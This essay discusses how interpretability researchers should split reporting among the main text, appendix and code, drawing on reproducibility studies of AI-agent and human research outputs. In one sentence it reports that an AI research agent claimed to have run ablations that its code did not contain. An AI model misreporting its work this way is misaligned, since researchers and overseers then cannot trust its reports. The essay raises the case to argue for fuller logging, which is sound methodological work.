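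The most serious concern is false assurance. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should be only one part of an evaluation and that passing an audit doesn't prove a study sound, though it should increase confidence in it. But they also want auditors to use the guidelines in medicine and other areas where mistakes can hurt people. A hospital's managers may lack the time or expertise to check what a pass was based on, and in the heart-attack example, an audit that skipped the choice of metric would have passed a misleading study. Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing what they checked, what they found and what they left out, without an overall verdict. The hospital would still need someone who can judge whether the unchecked parts matter for its patients.

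## What belongs in the main text, the appendix and the code

Auditors can check only what authors release, so authors have to decide how much to report and where to put it. Recording every setting in a long appendix is mostly compatible with writing a short paper about a few well-supported claims, because a setting can be available to anyone who needs it without taking up space in the main text.

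### The argument for an exhaustive appendix

Readers need some inputs more than others to judge a result. The IOI circuit's score varies so much with the ablation method that readers can't interpret it without knowing which method the researchers used. Batch size barely affects an average over hundreds of prompts, so readers need it only to repeat the experiment exactly.

A stronger point is that authors can't foresee which input will matter. Neel Nanda, who has co-written several papers on activation patching, notes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) that interpretability methods can give useless answers when researchers misapply them. He therefore needs to know details that may have seemed unimportant to the authors.

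Releasing code helps more than writing a longer appendix when authors don't notice a choice they made, because they can't describe it. For example, a team that loads GPT-2 with TransformerLens may not know that the library rewrites the weights by default, and would then leave this out of even a long appendix. Another team could discover it from the loading script and the library's version number.

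Space is also rarely a constraint, at least for text. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows nine pages of main text, or ten after acceptance, and doesn't count appendices towards the limit. Authors can also submit up to 100 MB of code and data in a separate file, which is plenty for prompts and scripts but not for activations. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each of which outputs 768 numbers per token, so storing these in 32-bit precision for 1,000 prompts of 15 tokens takes about 553 MB. ICML doesn't accept supplementary files with the final version of a paper, so authors who want to refer to code or data have to link to an archive.

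Web publications have even more room. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of long web articles, has no page limit, and its articles often include interactive figures that let readers inspect individual features. Readers' time is still limited, so it is useful to separate the method from the findings in a long report. In 2025, Anthropic published one article in the series on a method called circuit tracing and another on what it found by applying the method to a Claude model. Readers who mainly want the findings can start with the second article.

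### The argument for a short paper

Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. If authors don't choose what to leave out, he argues, readers may miss something more important. He still wants the technical detail to increase from the abstract to the appendix until another team could replicate the work, though he thinks appendices don't need much polish. He presents this advice as personal opinion, based on supervising more than 20 papers, mostly in interpretability.

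Reviewers also have limited time and may skip the appendix. ICML's *LLM Policy* requires them to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, and NeurIPS makes reading supplementary material optional. If a paper gives the replacement value for an ablation only in Appendix C, a reviewer can follow the rules and recommend the paper without learning that value. This is a good reason to put decisive choices in the main text, though the appendix can still be long.

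Too much detail can also hide a decisive choice. If a table lists 40 settings and "zero ablation" is in row 31, between the learning rate and the GPU type, few readers will notice it, even though it was disclosed. This risk is plausible but hard to measure, and authors can reduce it by repeating the important settings in the main text.

The last objection is that documentation takes time away from research. Recording settings takes little effort once someone has written a script that saves them with every run. Reconstructing them six months later takes much longer and may be impossible. Poor documentation also wastes readers' time, and a recent study measured how much.

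### Running the code behind 30 research outputs

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) compared what evaluators find when they run a project's code with what they find when they only read about it. It used 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. An AI agent produced 20 of them. Ten of these were attempts to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit, and ten were studies of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten outputs were human-written repositories that accompany published research.

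MechEvalAgent is a group of AI evaluators that run on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The evaluators compare the written claims with the code, run the code, and try to repeat the experiment without seeing the original report. They also test whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They record their verdicts on a pass-or-fail checklist, which human experts also filled in.

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that doesn't match the results. The evaluators caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found and raised 51 more. Their verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when Bai and colleagues took away the evaluators' access to the code or let them read it but not run it. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of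 the checks, compared with about 75% for the AI agent's projects.

An appendix couldn't fix some of the problems. One human-written repository, for a method that removes a concept from a model, had no code for two sets of experiments in the paper. Another had a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing closing brackets.

In one of the AI agent's replications, the main result depended on how many examples were used, which the agent didn't report. The agent studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer", and evaluated its circuit with a correlation between logits. It reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent had used the full dataset. The human expert who evaluated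 this project found no problem.

The higher number is the better result, so the agent hadn't picked a subset that made its circuit look better. The gap may also be sampling noise. If the agent calculated the correlation across the 20 examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. Adding "first 20 examples" after the number would have explained the discrepancy and let readers see that the estimate was imprecise.

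### How far to trust the totals

The 90% figure can include projects whose final results are reproducible, because the reproducibility checks include whether every block of code runs and whether any block repeats another. A project can fail one of these checks when the AI agent makes an error early on and fixes it in a later block, which happened often. The evaluators and the experts agreed on the check for repeated code only 30–40% of the time.

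The scoring rule also increases the number of failures. Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and failed an item if any run failed it. Suppose each run has a 3% chance of wrongly failing any given item in a flawless project. The three runs would still agree on 91% of the items, which is similar to the stability that Bai and colleagues report for most of their checks. But ten reproducibility items apply to every project, so the evaluators have 30 chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 60% of flawless projects would fail at least one item (1 − 0.97³⁰).

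With a majority vote instead, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. The most common failure was still a lack of error bars or significance tests, in 80% of the projects. That finding is more convincing than the 90%, because anyone can check a report for error bars.

The three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them evaluated each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed or whether outsiders would have read the checklist the same way. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. The number of extra problems is also uncertain. The appendix gives averages per project of 1.57 for coherence, 2.83 for reproducibility and 0.17 for generalisability, which would add up to about 137 extra problems over 30 projects, not 51. The two counts may cover different numbers of runs.

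Without the code or the ability to run it, the evaluators marked too many items as failures, including sound ones, and had to guess the answers to questions such as whether a block of code runs. So the fall in agreement to 45% doesn't show that the written reports were misleading, but it is good evidence that an AI evaluator can't replace running the code with reading about it.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In a study of how models represent uncertainty, an expert criticised the AI agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason. The reason was in the code, which switched models only if the first one failed to load. In a study of multilingual instructions, an expert noticed, and MechEvalAgent missed, that the support value of +0.13 the report gave for a neuron came from a single translation task, not from the average over all the tasks.

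The experts took an average of 3.35 hours to check each human-written repository, while MechEvalAgent took about an hour. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, so checking each one at the experts' pace would have taken about 72,000 hours. Human reviewers can't do that, but authors can make each check shorter. A guide to the code that takes a working day to write saves time overall if it saves ten readers an hour each.

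### What published details could and could not settle

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, relied on another team's published method. Circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, which learn sparse features that approximate what a model's MLPs compute. Each feature can affect its own layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the greater-than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons in this model that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

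The Transformer Circuits article gave enough detail for Goodfire to write its own code for building and pruning the graphs of connected features. The results partly matched the earlier work, since Goodfire found several influential features that promote larger numbers. It also found features that nobody had reported for this task, including one that promotes even numbers when the starting year is odd.

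But some features behaved differently from Hanna and colleagues' neurons. One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed to the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire says the reason for some of these patterns is unclear.

The post includes a detail that may explain the difference. Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt, the one about 1711, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. A feature that matters for 1711 may well be specific to the number 11, and Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might give a cleaner circuit. This detail isn't enough to identify the cause, because Hanna and colleagues also studied the model's own neurons, each of which adds one vector to the residual stream, while Goodfire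 studied transcoder features, each of which adds several vectors that Goodfire summed. But it does suggest a next experiment, which is to repeat the selection with the roughly 100 prompts that Goodfire had already used to analyse the features.

Goodfire also says it hand-picked its example features for their clear or interesting interpretations, so readers know not to treat them as typical.

The training details are less complete. Goodfire reports 100 million tokens of training text, 49,152 features per layer, an L0 of 79 and "59% token accuracy", and leaves the rest for a later post. It doesn't specify whether the 79 active features are in one layer or spread over all 12, which is a twelvefold difference. These gaps hardly affect what a reader can learn about the greater-than features, but a team that wants to train similar transcoders would have to guess the missing details.

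Haklay and colleagues ran into a different problem when they used published explanations as an answer key. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments to work out what each component of a known circuit does, then compared its explanations with those in six published analyses. The agent did fairly well, but some of the disagreements came from problems with the published explanations. For example, the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the expected pattern in the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, which led the team to test that label on other text. In a 64-head circuit for tracking objects, the agent also found several heads that didn't consistently behave as labeled. The original papers identified every head precisely but didn't give the rule behind each label.

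Publishing the answers also made it possible for models to memorize them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, though imperfectly, giving five duplicate-token heads where Wang and colleagues had three. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may therefore be partly remembering it. To test this, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't explain everything. At lower levels, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent remembered the answers or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

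Comparing final explanations also revealed little about how the agent had reached them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step scored about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, which is too many for an appendix, but a log of them lets readers check whether a particular label came from an experiment.

### A rule for placing each choice

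Reviewers may read only the main text, a team like Goodfire needs enough detail to write its own code, and some important choices are ones that the authors never noticed. This suggests three places for three kinds of information:

- **Main text:** any choice for which a reasonable alternative could reverse the conclusion.
- **Appendix:** whatever another team needs for a new implementation without the authors' code.
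- **Code and logs:** everything else, saved automatically where possible.

To apply the rule, authors can ask whether their conclusion would change if they used another value that a competent researcher might have chosen for a setting. If they have tested this, they can use the result to decide where the setting belongs. If they haven't, but have reason to think the setting matters, they should put it in the main text and say that they didn't try alternatives.

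The same setting can belong in different places in different papers. Batch size can stay in the code if a paper reports an average over many IOI prompts, but it belongs in the main text if the claim depends on a small shift in one prompt's logits.

The main weakness of the rule is that authors have an incentive to treat an inconvenient choice as a minor detail. A few items should therefore always be in the main text: the model, the number of examples, what the metric measures, what the intervention adds or replaces, and how many settings the authors tried. These usually fit in a few sentences. Authors may also misjudge in good faith what matters. If the code is complete, another team can discover the mistake, and the authors can move the setting to the main text in the next version.

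The history of the project belongs in the logs. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, point out that researchers usually present an idealised history of their work without the detours, while AI research agents record the whole process. They want agents to release a plan that shows how the hypotheses changed, the code, a guide to the code, and a report. In their case studies, an agent claimed to have run ablations that its code didn't contain, which nobody could have discovered from the report.

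A dated plan also shows which predictions came before the results. Nanda recommends tracking this, but warns that a prediction can succeed for the wrong reason. In the work on group operations, he predicted the representation-based algorithm before the team obtained its key evidence, but later researchers found a different explanation.

### The rule applied to a steering experiment

Suppose researchers want Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to admit more often that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. They build a steering vector and test it on 200 questions whose passage lacks the answer and 200 whose passage contains it. They claim that steering increases honest admissions without causing many false ones. They then change one setting at a time. The invented results below show the share of replies, before and after steering, in which the model says the answer is missing.

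| Change | Answer missing | Answer present | Where the setting goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: vector of length 6, added at every token | 31% → 58% | 4% → 9% | |
| Length 10 | 31% → 83% | 4% → 61% | Main text |
| Added only at the last token of the prompt | 31% → 34% | 4% → 4% | Main text |
| Greedy decoding instead of sampling | 29% → 60% | 3% → 8% | Appendix |
| Another judge model | 33% → 57% | 5% → 10% | Appendix |
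| Batches of 1 instead of 16 | 31% → 58% | 4% → 9% | Code |

At length 10, false admissions rise more than honest ones (57 points compared with 52), so the vector just makes the model claim that answers are missing. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt does almost nothing. Either change would reverse the conclusion, so the length and the token positions belong in the main text. The decoding method and the judge make little difference, but another team would still have to choose them, so they go in the appendix.

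The full record could look like this:

| | Main text | Appendix | Code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Revision, number format (BF16), system prompt | Library versions, GPU type, batch size, final token sequences |
| Data | 200 test questions of each kind, none of them used to build the vector | Source and licence; 150 contrast pairs, each with one question and two passages; 23 duplicates removed | All questions and passages, including the removed ones |
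| Intervention | Vector of length 6, added after layer 14 of 28 at every token of the prompt and reply | Difference between mean activations at the last prompt token, rescaled; nothing added at the start marker | The vector and the steering script |
| Metric | Share of replies that say the answer is missing | Judge's version, prompt and rubric; 93% agreement with human ratings on 100 replies | Every reply with its rating |
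| Decoding | Five sampled replies per question | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, up to 256 tokens; share of replies cut off; greedy results | Seeds and generated text |
| Search | 140 combinations of layer and length, tried on 100 other questions | Rule for choosing the best combination; results by layer | Results for all 140, with logs of abandoned runs |

The main-text column is short enough to write as a paragraph of about 120 words:

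> We steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding a vector of length 6 after layer 14, at every token of the prompt and reply. When the passage lacked the answer, 58% of replies correctly stated that it was missing, up from 31% without steering (95% interval for the increase: 21 to 33 points). When the passage contained the answer, 9% of replies wrongly stated that it was missing, up from 4% (2 to 8 points). At length 10, most replies made this error, and adding the vector only at the last prompt token had little effect. We chose the layer and length from 140 combinations using 100 questions, and tested the choice on 400 others, with five sampled replies each.

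This paragraph includes two results that limit the claim. An author who wanted a more impressive paper might have moved them to the appendix, where a reviewer could easily miss them.

### When the code and the text disagree

If a paper and its code describe different procedures, the reported number measures what the code actually did. In the acronym study, the written instructions called for the full dataset, but the reported correlation of 0.66 comes from only the first 20 examples. Anything the report implied about the full dataset was untested until MechEvalAgent ran the analysis on all of it.

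When the text and the code disagree, either may be wrong. The authors may have described a sensible method and made a mistake programming it, or improved the code and forgotten to update the text. They should say which happened, correct the error, and report both the old and the new number if the result changes.

The released code may also differ from the code that ran, because researchers often tidy it up before publication and keep editing it afterwards. Bai and colleagues report that they inspected the two faulty human-written repositories on 27 January 2026, which is helpful because the owners may have fixed them since. Authors can avoid this uncertainty by logging the exact code version with every result. They should also log which model actually loaded. In the study that fell back on GPT-2 Medium, a list of intended settings could have named the wrong model.

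The simplest way to prevent conflicts is to generate the paper's settings table from the file that the experiment reads. The table will then list the values the code used, but readers may still misunderstand what the code does with them. For example, Ronge and colleagues' text and table differ on what their steering coefficient multiplies. A worked example in the appendix, such as the length of one activation before and after steering, would resolve this and give other teams two numbers to check their own implementations against.

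### Closed models

The rule assumes that other researchers can run the code, which they can't do when only a company has access to the model's weights. For example, when Lindsey injected concepts into Claude's activations, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment. A paper like this should state the restriction in the main text and put more detail than usual in the appendix, because outsiders can check the work only by reimplementing it on another model.

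Steering depth and strength transfer better to other models when reported in relative terms. A company that doesn't want to disclose how many layers its model has can still say that it steered two-thirds of the way through, and give the vector's length as a percentage of the typical activation's length at that layer. These figures give other teams a starting point, though the best depth may differ between models, as it seems to for introspection in Claude and Llama.

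The best addition to a paper on a closed model is the same experiment on an open one. If the result holds there too, outsiders can check at least part of the claim, though they have to be careful about which part. For example, Goodfire's work on GPT-2 small is evidence that another team can implement circuit tracing and get interpretable features from it, but not evidence for what Anthropic found in Claude.

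Saved outputs are more important for closed models than for open ones. If a study of an open model doesn't release its generated text, another team can generate more. For a closed model, the original replies may be the only evidence, so researchers should release all of them, or a random sample if some are too sensitive to publish.

Many studies of open models depend on closed ones as tools. Haklay and colleagues studied circuits in open models, but their research agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and their judge was GPT-5. Companies can change or withdraw these models, and outside researchers can't always make them repeat the same answer. Haklay and colleagues dealt with the variation by analysing each component three times and grouping the components five times per analysis, then averaging the results. If researchers also save every input to the judge and every verdict, another team can give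 the same inputs to a different judge after the original is withdrawn. When the conclusion depends on the judge, the scores from both judges belong in the main text.
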